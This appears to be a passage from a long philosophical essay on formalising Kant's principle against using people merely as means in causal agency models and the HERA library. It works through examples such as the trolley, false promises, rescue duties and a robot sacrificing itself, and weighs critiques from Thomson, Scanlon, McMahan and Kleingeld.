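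Lindner and Bentzen deliberately leave death out of K. They argue that Bob's death destroys him, so it cannot benefit him. On their account, the suicide is wrong because Bob uses himself for something that does not advance him. The harm to himself is not what makes it wrong, since the amputation harms him too.

### Flowers for Alice

Bob gives Alice flowers because he wants to please Celia, who will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. The equations are:

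- aliceHappy := giveFlowers
- celiaHappy := aliceHappy

In K, each woman's happiness is good for her, and Bob's only goal is *celiaHappy*. If we set *aliceHappy* to false, *celiaHappy* becomes false too, so Alice's happiness is a cause of the goal. Because her happiness also affects her, Alice is a means. Celia's happiness does not affect Alice in this model, so Alice is not an end, and the test forbids the gift. If we add *aliceHappy* to Bob's goals and change nothing else, Alice is also an end and the gift is permissible.

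Nobody in this example is harmed. Utilitarianism permits the gift because all its effects are good, and the doctrine of double effect permits it because there is nothing bad for Bob to intend or to use. According to Lindner and Bentzen, no other principle formalised by then could forbid an action that affects nobody negatively. They acknowledge that the Kantian principle is demanding, since it also requires a taxi passenger to have the driver's earnings among the goals of the ride.

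### The false promise

Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending never to repay her. The equation is *keepsMoneyForever := borrow*, and Bob's goal is to keep the money. K records that borrowing and keeping the money are both good for Bob and bad for Alice. Borrowing affects Alice and causes the goal, so she is a means. She fails both conditions for being an end, because no goal benefits her and Bob's goal harms her. The test therefore forbids the loan however little Alice would miss the money, whereas a utilitarian would have to consider how much it mattered to each of them.

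The model contains no promise, however. If we rename *borrow* to *steal*, every step of the calculation stays the same. Kant's explanation did depend on the deception. He wrote that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and most modern accounts of using people start from that passage. (He also had a separate argument against false promises from the formula of universal law.)

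The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Onora O'Neill's account, on which we treat others merely as means if they cannot consent to what we do to them. Deceived people have no chance to refuse, because they do not know what is going on. On another account, a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan treats the lender merely as a means because the lender cannot share the borrower's end. It would be irrational to make a loan while aiming never to get the money back.

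Lindner and Bentzen's test depends on benefit to the person rather than consent, and an action can have one without the other. The care robot lies to Mr Smith for the sake of his health, and the lie works by giving him a false belief. He is both a means and an end, so the Kantian test permits the lie, which the principle of double effect forbids. On O'Neill's account, the lie would be wrong because the robot uses him merely as a means.

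Requiring consent also causes problems. A passerby who resuscitates a collapsed jogger plainly does nothing wrong, even though the jogger cannot consent, so the benefit test gives the better answer in this case. It works less well for a harmless lie told to a sister-in-law to keep a surprise party secret. The test forbids the lie if it affects her and the party is only for someone else.

### The switch under both readings

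For the trolley, Lindner and Bentzen give each person a separate variable. Persons 1 to 5 are on the main track and person 6 is on the side track:

- survive1 := pull, and likewise for *survive2* to *survive5*
- survive6 := not pull

In K, surviving is good for each person and dying is bad for them. The goals of pulling the lever are the survival of each of the five people.

Under Reading 1, we ask whether the death of person 6 helps to bring about a goal. It does not, because the other five still survive if we set *survive6* to true while the lever stays pulled. Person 6 is not a means, so they need not be an end. The other five are affected by their own survival, which is a goal, so they are both means and ends, and the test permits pulling the lever.

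Under Reading 2, person 6 counts as a means simply because the death is a direct consequence of pulling and affects person 6. No goal benefits person 6, so the test forbids pulling. In the conference version of the paper, Lindner and Bentzen add that refraining is permissible under both readings. Since pulling and refraining are the only options, Reading 2 makes it obligatory to let the five die.

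The formalism needs a small change for this to work. The definitions allow only plain variables as v, but the event that affects person 6 is the negation of *survive6*. A false variable cannot be a direct consequence of anything, so a program that followed the definitions exactly would not find person 6 and would permit pulling under Reading 2 as well. Replacing *survive6* with a variable for dying would avoid the problem.

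The table compares the verdicts with those of the earlier principles. It assumes that a life is worth more than a leg.

| Action | Utilitarian | Double effect | Kantian, Reading 1 | Kantian, Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amputating Bob's leg to save him | permissible | forbidden | permissible | permissible |
| Lying to Mr Smith for his health | permissible | forbidden | permissible | permissible |
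| Giving Alice flowers only to please Celia | permissible | permissible | forbidden | forbidden |
| Pulling the lever | permissible | permissible | permissible | forbidden |

### How much depends on the affect relation

The structural equations can at least be checked against the world, by pulling the lever or pressing the switch. The entries in K are different, since many of them are judgements about what is good for people. In the suicide case, those judgements settle the verdict:

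| Entries for Bob in K | Means? | End? | Suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | permissible |
| The act affects him | yes | no | forbidden |
| The act affects him and death is bad for him | yes | no | forbidden |
| The act affects him and death is good for him | yes | yes | permissible |

Many people believe that death can be good for someone in unbearable pain. A modeller who agrees will add a plus for *dead*, and the program will then permit suicide for the same reason that it permits amputation. Lindner and Bentzen may be right that the dead cannot benefit, but they made that argument themselves, outside the program, and recorded its conclusion by leaving the entry for *dead* blank.

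The goal is also questionable, because Bob wants to die only to escape the pain. If we add *painStops := dead*, make *painStops* the goal, and mark it as good for him, suicide is permissible even if death itself is bad for him. To prevent this, Lindner and Bentzen would have to say that relief cannot benefit someone who no longer exists, which is the same premise again.

The test's result also depends on which variable K attaches an effect to. In the suicide, amputation and false promise models, K attaches an effect to the act itself. In the trolley model, it attaches effects only to survival and death. If we treat the lever like the suicide and add the entry (*pull*, person 6, −), pulling the lever affects person 6 and causes the five survivals. Person 6 is then a means under Reading 1, and the test forbids the switch, even though the equations, the deaths and the goals have not changed.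 The new entry is not obviously mistaken, since pulling a lever that kills someone does affect that person.

If K attached every effect of an action to the action as well, the difference between the readings would disappear. Anyone affected by a direct consequence would also be affected by the action, so they would be a means under Reading 1 too, as long as the action causes at least one of its goals. The permission to throw the switch therefore depends on leaving some effects unattached to the action.

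One possible rule attaches an effect only to the event in which the harm finally occurs. This permits flipping the switch, but if "on the track" and "dead" are separate variables, it also permits pushing the big man off the footbridge, because his death does not stop the trolley and his being on the track would have no entry in K.

A better rule is to attach an effect to every variable that describes something happening to the person. The big man's being on the track then has an effect attached, because it happens to him, but the trolley's turning does not, because it happens only to the trolley. With this rule, Reading 1 forbids the push and permits the switch, however finely we divide the effects. The definition of means ignores whether an effect is good or bad, so we only have to agree that landing on the track affects the man, not that it harms him. In this respect Reading 1 resembles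 Quinn's idea of direct agency, and it handles the problem of closeness better than HERA's version of double effect does.

But applying even this rule takes judgement. Turning the trolley puts person 6 in mortal danger, which is arguably something that happens to a person. If we count that danger, Reading 1 again forbids turning the trolley.

The same uncertainty affects cases of self-sacrifice. Defenders of double effect distinguish suicide from the act of a soldier who jumps on a grenade, because the soldier intends to shield others and merely foresees dying. Suppose the soldier's body muffles the blast, and this both kills the soldier and saves the others. If K records only that the death is bad for the soldier, Reading 1 permits the jump. If K also records that muffling the blast affects the soldier, the soldier is a means to a goal that benefits only other people, so Reading 1 forbids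 the jump, just as it forbids suicide. Reading 2 forbids the jump in both cases.

The Kantian test has a further problem that no choice of entries in K solves neatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an usher at a concert who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child falling through a balcony railing. The push affects the spectator and is necessary for saving the child, so the test forbids it unless the usher also aims at something good for the spectator. Yet the usher does not seem to use the spectator, who is only in the way. Several philosophers therefore add that we use people only if we intend their presence or participation to contribute to our end.

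Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test of removing people from the situation could supply part of this condition. Without the spectator, the usher would still reach the child, so the spectator would not count as used. Lindner and Bentzen's models list the people involved, so one might add a version of that test to them, but the published definitions do not include one.

### Does the agent's goal affect what is permissible?

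The two flower models differ only in what Bob wants. Alice receives the same flowers and is equally happy, yet one gift is permissible and the other is forbidden. Many philosophers think permissibility cannot depend on an agent's aims in this way.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued this with the example of a bomber pilot, which McMahan (2009) quotes and discusses in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*. A pilot in a just war asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. The bombs will destroy both. Thomson thought it would be very odd to reply that he may do so if he intends to destroy the facility, but not if he intends to kill the children and terrorise the enemy. She doubted that anyone could think he should decide by "looking inward for the intention with which he would be dropping them".

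She made the same point about a dying patient who wants a painkiller that will also be fatal. A doctor who hates the patient and looks forward to the death has a serious moral fault, but it does not follow that the patient should have to wait for a kinder doctor. Holton's *Moral resolutions, temptation, and the doctrine of double effect* quotes a legal version of the argument, whose author thinks that whether the doctor may give the drug should depend on the patient's condition and wishes.

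T. M. Scanlon's half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* explains why intentions seem to matter to permissibility when, in his view, they do not. We use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided. Suppose I break a promise to make money. A critic may say afterwards that I was wrong to treat my profit as a good enough reason. But the act was wrong because I had promised, which is also what I should have considered beforehand. Similarly, terror bombing is wrong because killing civilians is not a military objective that could justify the deaths, whatever the pilot intends.

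*Moral Dimensions* (Scanlon, 2008) developed this into a general account, in which permissibility can seem to depend on the agent's reasons but does not. Wołk summarises the account as separating three questions: whether others could reasonably object to the act, what it expresses, and whether the agent deserves blame. This suggests that Bob's indifference to Alice changes what the gift means and what we should think of him, but does not make giving the flowers wrong.

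Derek Parfit's example of a gangster buying coffee makes the Kantian verdict look worse. The gangster regards the barista as a mere tool and would treat her however suited him, but he pays and leaves. Parfit thought the purchase was not wrong, though the gangster's attitude was bad. Lindner and Bentzen's test forbids the purchase because the barista is a means and the gangster's only goal is coffee.

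McMahan defends the relevance of intention, although he thinks double effect has probably become a minority position among moral philosophers. He replies to the pilot example that people deciding what to do rarely have a settled intention to inspect. They usually form one after working out what is permissible. If a pilot already plans to terrorise the enemy, he is really asking whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and McMahan's answer is no.

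Thomson gives a harder case, in which Alfred wants his wife dead and plans to give her something he believes is poison, but which is actually the only cure for her illness. It seems absurd to forbid him to give it to her. McMahan answers that Alfred may give it to her with an acceptable intention, but not with the intention of killing her. Alfred's unwillingness to do the permissible thing does not make his other options permissible. McMahan also points out that Alfred's false belief complicates the example, since an act can be permissible given the facts but not given what the agent believes.

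McMahan denies that this implies we should stop Alfred and let his wife die. We have much stronger reasons to prevent harm than to prevent other people from acting on bad intentions, so we should encourage Alfred to go ahead. For the same reason, a commander may choose a skilled pilot who wants to kill civilians over an incompetent one with good intentions, if the raid itself is justified.

Scanlon objected that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. He imagined a woman who saves a man she hates, only because his death would give his heir more money to spend on a political campaign against her. She cannot decide to care about him. So if saving him for this reason were impermissible, she would have no permissible way to save him.

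McMahan replies that this misstates what defenders of intention believe. They require people only to avoid acting for wrongful reasons, not to act for the right one. Wanting to limit an opponent's campaign funds is not wrongful, so the rescue is permissible. Similarly, someone who refrains from stealing only because they fear prison does nothing wrong.

This reply does not help Lindner and Bentzen's test, which requires more than the absence of a wrongful goal. Consider the rescue as a Kantian model:

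- manLives := rescue
- heirInherits := not manLives

The woman's goal is to keep the heir from inheriting. The man's survival affects him and brings about the goal, so he is a means. The goal does not benefit him, so he is not an end, and the test forbids the rescue. If refraining is a separate action that appears in no equation, the test permits leaving him to die. A modeller could follow McMahan's reply to the Alfred case and list "rescue him for his own sake" as another action with its own goal set, which the test would permit. But the test would still forbid the woman's actual rescue, which Scanlon and McMahan agree is permissible.

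Wanting to please Celia is likewise not a wrongful aim, so McMahan's argument gives no reason to forbid the gift of flowers. Moschella's (2023) defence of double effect in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* gives no reason either. Moschella argues that what we choose as an end or a means is more fully under our control than foreseen side effects, and shapes our character in a way they do not. She adds that we cannot avoid all side effects on human goods, because choosing one good always means neglecting others. These are reasons for a strict rule against intending *damage* to basic goods such as life and friendship, but Bob need not intend any such damage.

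In *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, FitzPatrick (2003) replies that Thomson misunderstands how intentions enter into double effect. He uses a type-token distinction to reformulate the principle so that it avoids her objection. Some philosophers have proposed that an act is permissible if *some* agent could do it with a good intention, whatever the actual agent intends. This would permit the hateful doctor to treat the patient, but it would also permit Bob's gift, since someone else could give Alice the same flowers for her own sake.

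The dispute over harmful means is more evenly balanced. Thomson's loop case is one piece of evidence against double effect. In this case, the side track curves back to the main track, so the trolley would come round and kill the five if it did not hit the one person on the loop. Thomson thought it permissible to divert the trolley here too, because an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference. But here the collision saves the five, so Reading 1 forbids diverting the trolley, as long as K records that the collision affects the person it kills.

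McMahan does not share Thomson's intuition. He imagines that the bystander throws the switch and then finds she can free the person on the loop. He thinks she must do so, even though the five will then die. If so, it is hard to see how she could have been entitled to aim the trolley at that person.

McMahan also argues that critics of intention risk losing the distinction between killing and letting die, which they want to keep. Frances Kamm holds that a terror bomber's victims have no right that he act for a good reason, since his reasons do not change what happens to them. But suppose an enemy is about to murder someone, and you may stand aside because a rescue would break several of your bones. Instead, you shoot the victim yourself so that his organs remain usable for transplants. He would have died at the same time anyway, yet he seems to have a right that you not kill him. McMahan suggests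 that if a right can depend on who does the killing, it might also depend on whether the killing is intended.

These arguments give some support to a model that treats harmful means more severely than side effects, but not to one that forbids a harmless gift because of what the giver left out of his goals. Scanlon's discussion offers a better way to find something wrong with the gift. He describes a man who confides his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but is secretly planning to use them in a comic novel. The friend does wrong, but only because he lets the man go on confiding in him under a false assumption.

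Alice might likewise accept the flowers only because she thinks Bob cares about her, in which case Bob takes advantage of her mistake. He does not if she knows about the plan and is glad to help cheer Celia up. Lindner and Bentzen's test forbids the gift in both cases, because the model has no variable for what Alice believes and the definitions of means and end do not include consent.

### From a model file to a verdict

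Lindner and Bentzen added the Kantian test to HERA, which is available as a Python package called *ethics*. The user writes a model as a text file and loads it with one action set to true. The file for the suicide case contains the following:

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| actions | suicide | Bob's only listed action |
| background | empty | no background conditions |
| consequences | dead | the one possible result |
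| patients | Bob | the only person who counts here |
| mechanisms | dead: suicide | the structural equation |
| affects | suicide: Bob, +; dead: empty | the affect relation K |
| goals | suicide: dead | the goal set |

The program first computes the truth values of the consequences, which sets *dead* to true. It can then check any logical formula against the model. It returns True when asked whether Bob is a means under Reading 1 and False when asked whether he is an end. It also returns False for the whole principle, which means that the suicide is impermissible.

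The last release listed on piwheels' *ethics* page is version 0.22.3, from October 2019. The library is now maintained on GitHub, and slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* course direct users to the repository there.

The software makes it easy to see how a verdict depends on what the modeller wrote. In the suicide file, the list of people whom *dead* affects is empty. If the user adds Bob to it with a plus sign and reruns the same commands, the definitions require the program to return True for the principle.

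## Duties the Kantian model misses or misstates

Lindner and Bentzen built their test around Kant's strict duties, which rule out particular acts. They had more difficulty with his wide duties, which are to help others and to develop one's own talents. They added a second principle to cover the duty to help others, but they say they cannot account for the duty to develop one's talents.

### The drowning stranger

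Alice has had an accident and is drowning. Bob could save her, but he has everything he needs and does not want to help. The model has one equation:

- drown := accident and not rescue

Bob can *rescue* Alice from drowning or *refrain*. In the affect relation K, drowning is bad for Alice and not drowning is good for her. The goal of rescuing is that she does not drown, and refraining has an empty goal set.

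Suppose Bob refrains. As in HERA's trolley model, *refrain* appears in no equation, so it is not a but-for cause of anything that affects Alice. She is therefore not treated as a means under either reading, and the test permits Bob to refrain.

Under Reading 2, this permission depends on notation, just as the verdict on refraining did in the trolley case. If the modeller writes *drown := accident and refrain* instead, refraining becomes a but-for cause of the drowning, which makes Alice a means. None of Bob's goals benefits her, so Reading 2 forbids Bob from refraining. Reading 1 still permits it, because her drowning does not help bring about any of his goals.

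The notation matters even more if Bob wants Alice dead. Suppose he stands to inherit from her and refrains from rescuing her for that reason, so that *drown* is his goal. Under both readings, standing by is then impermissible if the equation contains *refrain* but permissible if it contains *not rescue*.

The model is right, by Kant's own account, that the original Bob does not use Alice. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, points out that Kant explicitly denied that a person who refuses to help uses the one in need merely as a means. But she adds that letting someone drown out of self-interest is still wrong on his view, because the formula of humanity also requires us to promote humanity as an end. The model's finding that Bob does not use Alice therefore covers only half of the formula.

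### Counting the people one helps

To cover the other half, Lindner and Bentzen add the meritorious principle, which requires the agent to choose, from the actions that pass the test, one whose goals benefit the most patients. If several actions tie, the agent may choose any of them, freely or at random. They base the principle on Kant's remark that everyone should try to further the ends of others as far as they can. The goal of rescuing Alice benefits one patient and refraining has no goals, so Bob must rescue her.

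This result depends on the empty goal set. Kant held that every action has an end, and Bob presumably walks on because he would like to enjoy his afternoon. If we add *enjoysAfternoon := refrain*, mark it as good for Bob and make it the goal of refraining, then refraining also benefits one patient, because the model's definition counts the agent as a patient. The two actions then tie, and under the model Bob may leave Alice to drown.

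The obvious repair is to leave the agent out of the count, and Kant gives a reason to do so. He thought we have a duty to adopt two ends, our own perfection and the happiness of others. Our own happiness could not be a duty because we all inevitably want it. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible extra condition, to prevent as many people as possible from being harmed by circumstances, which would also break the tie in Alice's favour.

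Neither change fixes the counting. Suppose Bob could spend the same few minutes putting sun cream on two children who would otherwise burn. This would benefit two people and protect two from harm, while rescuing Alice would benefit and protect only one. Under the principle, Bob should therefore let her drown, with or without the extra condition. Since K leaves out the size of an effect, the program cannot give a life more weight than sunburn.

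### How much help does Kant require?

The meritorious principle also demands the maximum. If one permissible action would benefit more people than another, the agent has to choose it.

Kant's own account of the duty to help others is looser. He wrote that a person may do more or less to fulfil it, and that nobody can assign it definite limits. A person has to sacrifice part of their welfare to others, but a maxim of giving up one's own true needs for others' happiness would contradict itself as a universal law. Fulfilling a wide duty like this one earns merit, which Kant marked +a. Failing to fulfil it is usually a lack of virtue, marked 0, and becomes a vice, marked −a, only when the agent makes it a principle not to help. A program that sorts actions into the chosen one and the rest cannot represent this scale.

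Commentators disagree about how much freedom the latitude gives. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, defends a "latitudinal" interpretation, on which I may sometimes pass up a chance to help simply because I would rather do something else. Wilson (2017) attributes a similar view to Thomas Hill. On the opposing "rigorist" view, which Galvin finds in Kleingeld and Jens Timmermann, I may decline to help only when another duty limits this one. A student may put off charitable work to revise for an exam, since improving herself is also a duty, but she may have to stop revising to help an injured hiker. On Timmermann's view, donors may choose between two equally effective charities, but they may not keep the money.

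Much of the dispute is about Kant's statement that a wide duty gives no permission to make exceptions, "but only the permission to limit one maxim of duty by another", as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbour. Galvin reads this as one example of how someone can do less without giving up the duty, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the word "only".

Galvin's argument from debts is better. If I owe you five dollars, I may pay in cash or by cheque, but I may not pay only one dollar. So even strict duties leave some choice of method. For wide duties to differ from strict ones, they must also leave some choice about how much to do, which Kant's preceding sentence also suggests. Galvin concludes that Kant does not require us to help on every occasion or to help as much as possible.

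The meritorious principle conflicts with both interpretations because it does not allow the freedom to do less that Galvin describes or include the limits that rigorists accept. If Bob can help either his mother or two strangers, the principle requires him to help the strangers, although Kant's own example of such a limit is love of one's parents.

A better principle would still have to require Bob to rescue Alice. Even Galvin thinks that a person can do too little, and his example is Elon Musk writing Oxfam a cheque for five dollars. *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness* (2015), a paper on duties of rescue, proposes that latitude "shrinks away" in certain circumstances. This would explain why Bob may ignore some charity appeals but not a drowning woman in front of him. To apply the proposal, a program would need information about how badly the person needs help, how much the agent would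 sacrifice by helping and perhaps what the agent has done for others before. Kantian causal agency models contain none of this. They also attach goals to single actions, so they cannot represent an end that someone holds for years and acts on occasionally.

### The unused talent

Bob has the talent to become a great artist but wonders whether he may just be lazy and enjoy life. Lindner and Bentzen do not write out a model for this case, but it is easy to supply one:

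- enjoysLife := laze
- makesArt := practise

Each action has a consequence that is good for Bob, and that consequence is the action's goal. Bob is therefore both a means and an end whichever action he chooses, so the test permits both. The meritorious principle doesn't distinguish between them either, because each action benefits one person. If we leave the agent out of the count, as the drowning case seemed to require, neither action benefits anyone, and they are still equal.

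Adding people who would enjoy Bob's paintings would produce the verdict Lindner and Bentzen want, but they reject this because Kant regarded the duty as one Bob owes to himself. We could also delete the entry that makes enjoying life good for Bob. If the agent still counts, practising then wins one to nothing, but only because the model falsely implies that Bob gets nothing from his leisure.

K can represent only benefits and harms, but Kant's argument relies on neither. Kant thought that the power to set oneself ends distinguishes humanity, and that we therefore have a duty to develop our abilities regardless of the advantage they bring us. His maxim was to cultivate mind and body for whatever ends may come up, since we don't know which we will adopt. Lindner and Bentzen write that they do not see what advancing humanity could consist in beyond a feeling of happiness, but for Kant it consists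 in being able to do more things.

A causal model could represent part of this answer. Suppose we add a background condition for what Bob may later want:

- canPaint := practise
- paints := canPaint and wantsToPaint

If Bob practises, whether he paints depends on whether he comes to want to, but if he lazes, he doesn't paint either way. We could therefore say that an action develops a capacity when it makes an otherwise unattainable outcome depend on the agent's later wishes. This definition does not mention benefit, and it works even if Bob never wants to paint.

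A modeller would still have to add the premise that people have a duty to develop their own capacities but not other people's. Kant denied that anyone can have a duty to perfect someone else, because a person's perfection lies in setting their own ends, which nobody else can do for them.

The new principle should not forbid laziness outright. Kant wrote that reason does not prescribe how far people should develop their abilities, and he largely left them to choose which ones to develop. Bob does nothing wrong if he gives up painting for chess, or spends an afternoon on the sofa. The model's permission to laze is reasonable for one afternoon, but the model would also permit a plan to waste a lifetime.

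### The taxi driver and the attacker

The model also condemns some ordinary behaviour. One example is the taxi ride, which we can represent as follows:

- driverDrives := hire
- arrives := driverDrives
- driverPaid := hire

In K, driving affects the driver and being paid is good for him. If the passenger's only goal is to arrive, the driver is a means but not an end, so the test forbids the ride even if the passenger is polite and pays in full. The ride becomes permissible if the passenger also aims at the driver's being paid. Lindner and Bentzen accept this, along with the stranger consequence that someone fighting off a potential murderer must have keeping the murderer out of jail as one of their goals.

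Under the Kantian model, a victim who fights only to stay alive therefore acts impermissibly. So does a victim who also hopes that the police will catch the attacker, because that goal harms the attacker. Killing an attacker in self-defence might never be permissible under the model, since Lindner and Bentzen argued in the suicide case that death cannot benefit the person who dies.

One response is that the victim does not use the attacker at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test, which removes a person from the situation, supports this because without the attacker there would be no danger, whereas without the driver the passenger would not arrive. But this response fails in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where someone attacked by two muggers escapes by violently pushing one into the other. The victim uses the mugger he pushes, but many would deny that he acts wrongly.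 We therefore need a better account of what the word "merely" adds.

### Consent, shared ends and attitudes

Many Kant scholars have looked for the answer in consent, as Fahmy (2023), in *Never Merely as a Means*, observes. On Onora O'Neill's account, people can consent to how someone uses them only if they could prevent it by refusing. An intervention can test for this. We give the driver a variable *refuses* and write *driverDrives := hire and not refuses*. If we set *refuses* to true, the passenger does not arrive, so the driver had a real choice. A mugging looks different:

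- handsOver := threaten and not refuses
- takenByForce := threaten and refuses
- muggerGetsMoney := handsOver or takenByForce

Here the mugger gets the money whether or not the victim refuses. The model can therefore represent coercion with one extra variable per person. This would improve on Lindner and Bentzen's test, which depends only on who benefits.

The intervention does not show that Bob's false promise is wrong, because Alice could have refused to lend him the 100 dollars. To cover deception, the model would need another variable for whether each person knows what the agent is doing, and a rule that they must know.

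That rule may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes young men lost on a mountain who secretly follow an experienced hiker down because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. He has no chance to decide whether to guide them, so on Christine Korsgaard's version of the account they may be using him merely as a means. Some philosophers find this implausible.

A simpler model would require each person's actual consent, which the taxi driver gave, and record it in a variable, but Kleingeld argues that consent alone does not show that the agent acts acceptably. She imagines a genocidal dictator who performs dangerous medical experiments on members of a persecuted group. One victim, a radical utilitarian, genuinely consents because he believes the results will help humanity. The dictator does not care whether he consents and would have used him anyway, so it would be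 odd to say that she uses every victim except him merely as a means.

Kleingeld's test therefore concerns the agent's reasoning. An agent uses someone merely as a means if she uses them without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent. Causal agency models cannot express this condition, because their structural equations govern only consequences. To apply Kleingeld's account, we would have to give the action an equation, such as *experiment := wantsResults and consents*, then set *consents* to false and check whether the agent would still experiment.

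Even this would not be quite enough. In a variant of the example, the dictator picks only victims who consent, because she finds this funny. Her choice depends on their consent, but an equation cannot show that her reason is amusement rather than moral principle.

Kleingeld also distinguishes the permissibility of an act from that of the agent's maxim, which would help with the taxi and with the flowers for Alice. She imagines someone who resuscitates an unconscious jogger solely to become famous. He uses the jogger merely as a means, and his maxim is impermissible, but resuscitating her is still permissible. Kant similarly held that a shopkeeper who charges children the normal price out of self-interest still acts in accordance with duty. Lindner and Bentzen's program returns a single verdict on the action and its goals together. Separate verdicts on the outward act and on the agent's reasoning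 would make it possible to criticise the passenger's indifference without forbidding the ride.

In another family of accounts, the test is whether the person could share the agent's end. In the version closest to a causal model, a person cannot share an end if achieving it would thwart an end of their own that they are unwilling to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who wants to take the heart and lungs of a healthy patient who wants to attend his daughter's wedding. We could represent this by giving a goal set to every moral patient as well as the agent. Their goals conflict if setting the agent's goal to true makes one of the patient's goals false. This test forbids the false promise, since Alice wants her money back, and permits the taxi ride. But it also seems to forbid playing fairly to win a championship, because an opponent who wants the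 title cannot share that end.

Derek Parfit and Robert Audi focus on attitude. On Parfit's rough definition, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them and regard them as a mere tool, to be treated in whatever way best serves our aims. Most taxi passengers would not harm the driver to save five minutes, so they do not treat the driver merely as a means. To represent this, a model would need to include what the agent would do in other situations, especially ones where mistreating the person would serve the agent's aims. But the account departs from Kant, because a false promiser who would not go so far as to bankrupt the lender does not regard the lender as a mere tool, and Kant's own example would no longer count as treating someone merely as a means.

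The table applies these accounts to a passenger who pays but wants only to arrive, and to the victim of the two muggers:

| Account | What the model needs | Is the driver merely a means? | Is the mugger merely a means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit (Lindner and Bentzen) | goal sets and the affect relation | yes | yes |
| Possible consent | variables for refusing and for knowing the plan | no | yes |
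| Consent as a condition (Kleingeld) | a consent variable and an equation for the agent's choice | no, if the passenger would accept a refusal | yes |
| Shared ends | a goal set for every patient | no | yes |
| Attitude | the agent's choices in other situations | no | no |

The consent and shared-ends accounts would handle the taxi case better than the benefit test does, but they do no better with the mugger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible exemption for using someone to prevent them from treating a person merely as a means. To apply this exemption, a program would have to judge the mugger's action before the victim's. The model would then need actions and goals for both of them, but Lindner and Bentzen's models have only one agent.

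Fahmy's definition avoids such counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that we use people merely as means when our use of them violates a duty we owe them. This may well be true, but it is of little use to a programmer, who would have to enter the duties that the program was supposed to find.

### Who belongs on the list of patients

All of these tests need a list of the people who count, which the modeller writes before the program runs. If the list for the false promise includes Bob but not Alice, the test permits the fraud. Bob is affected by the loan and benefits from its goal, so he is both a means and an end, and the test never checks Alice.

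The definition requires the agent to be on the list, but Lindner and Bentzen leave the agent out of two of their models, the trolley and the false promise. Neither omission changes the verdict, because nothing in the trolley model affects the person at the lever, and Bob, as we have just seen, passes the test in the false promise.

Other choices about who must be treated as an end are more contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that readers of Kant disagree about human embryos and people in a persistent vegetative state, and raises the question of whether chimpanzees or dolphins should count. If horses count, a rider's goals must include something good for the horse.

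In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) doubts that a machine could decide by itself who is a person or who is being treated as a mere means. Software that perfectly distinguished humans from non-humans might still not capture what philosophers mean by a person, and philosophers disagree about that meaning. McDonald thinks that telling a means from a mere means requires similar ethical insight. Lindner and Bentzen's program does make this distinction, but only after someone has entered the patients, the goals and the affect relation.

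The model can represent duties to oneself because it includes the agent, but it captures only some of them. Kant thought that a liar violates a duty to himself. In the model, someone who lies for his own profit is both a means and an end, so the test doesn't count the lie as a wrong to him. The problem may not lie entirely with the model, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is hard to see how a liar treats himself merely as a means.

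Replacing benefit with consent would make these duties even harder to represent, since Bob presumably consents to his own suicide. Kleingeld leaves the use of oneself for separate treatment, but she notes that Kant did not think people automatically agree with what they do to themselves, and that he described using oneself merely as a means as a kind of inner disagreement.

### A machine asked to sacrifice itself

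Lindner and Bentzen hope that robots will use their test, which would make the robot the agent and therefore one of the patients. Consider a robot that can step under a falling beam to save a worker:

- beamHitsRobot := step
- workerLives := beamHitsRobot

The goal is for the worker to live. If K lists the impact as bad for the robot, both readings forbid the robot to save the worker, just as they can forbid a soldier to jump on a grenade.

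If the robot instead carries the worker out of a fire and is burned in the process, the burning is a side effect. Reading 1 permits the rescue and Reading 2 forbids it. Routine work could also be a problem. If cleaning a sewer wears out the robot's joints and K attaches this harm to the cleaning itself, the robot may do the job only if it also aims at something good for itself.

A modeller can avoid all this and still satisfy the definition by keeping the robot on the list and giving it no entries in K. The robot then never counts as a means, and both readings permit the rescues and the cleaning. But leaving out the entries implies the substantive claim that nothing the robot does can be good or bad for it.

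Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker defend that claim in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Kim and Schönecker (2022). Consistent with the model, they hold that if robots had moral personality, they would have rights and duties to themselves, and we could not make them sacrifice themselves to protect human lives. But they argue that robots lack moral personality, because a moral agent in Kant's sense must make the moral law binding on itself, whereas a robot's rules ultimately come from outside, even if it learned them.

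Being a patient might require less than being an agent, so Benossi and Bernecker also consider two more generous Kantian views. Allen Wood thinks we should respect parts of rational nature wherever we find them, including animals' ability to have preferences and act on them. Korsgaard holds that animals are ends in themselves because things can be good or bad for them. Benossi and Bernecker argue that robots fail these standards too, because even a robot that seemed to feel pain or desire would do so only as a direct or indirect result of our programming.

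This last step is the weakest part of their case. Many of people's desires come from evolution and upbringing, and satisfying those desires can still be good for them. The origin of a robot's behaviour may be a reason to doubt that it has desires, but if it did have them, their origin would not rule out things being good or bad for it.

Benossi and Bernecker follow Kant's account of animals and derive limits on what we may do with robots from duties to human beings, including ourselves. They argue, for example, that letting autonomous robots kill people in war disregards the dignity of those who die, even if it spares soldiers the trauma of killing. In a Kantian causal agency model, those limits would depend on the entries for the people involved, and the robot's own entries could stay empty.

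## Judging a whole plan instead of a single action

The tests described so far judge one action at a time, but a robot that fetches medicine or mends a pipe carries out a sequence of actions. Lindner and colleagues extended several ethical principles to whole sequences in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) and published a journal version in 2020. They built on automated planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal.

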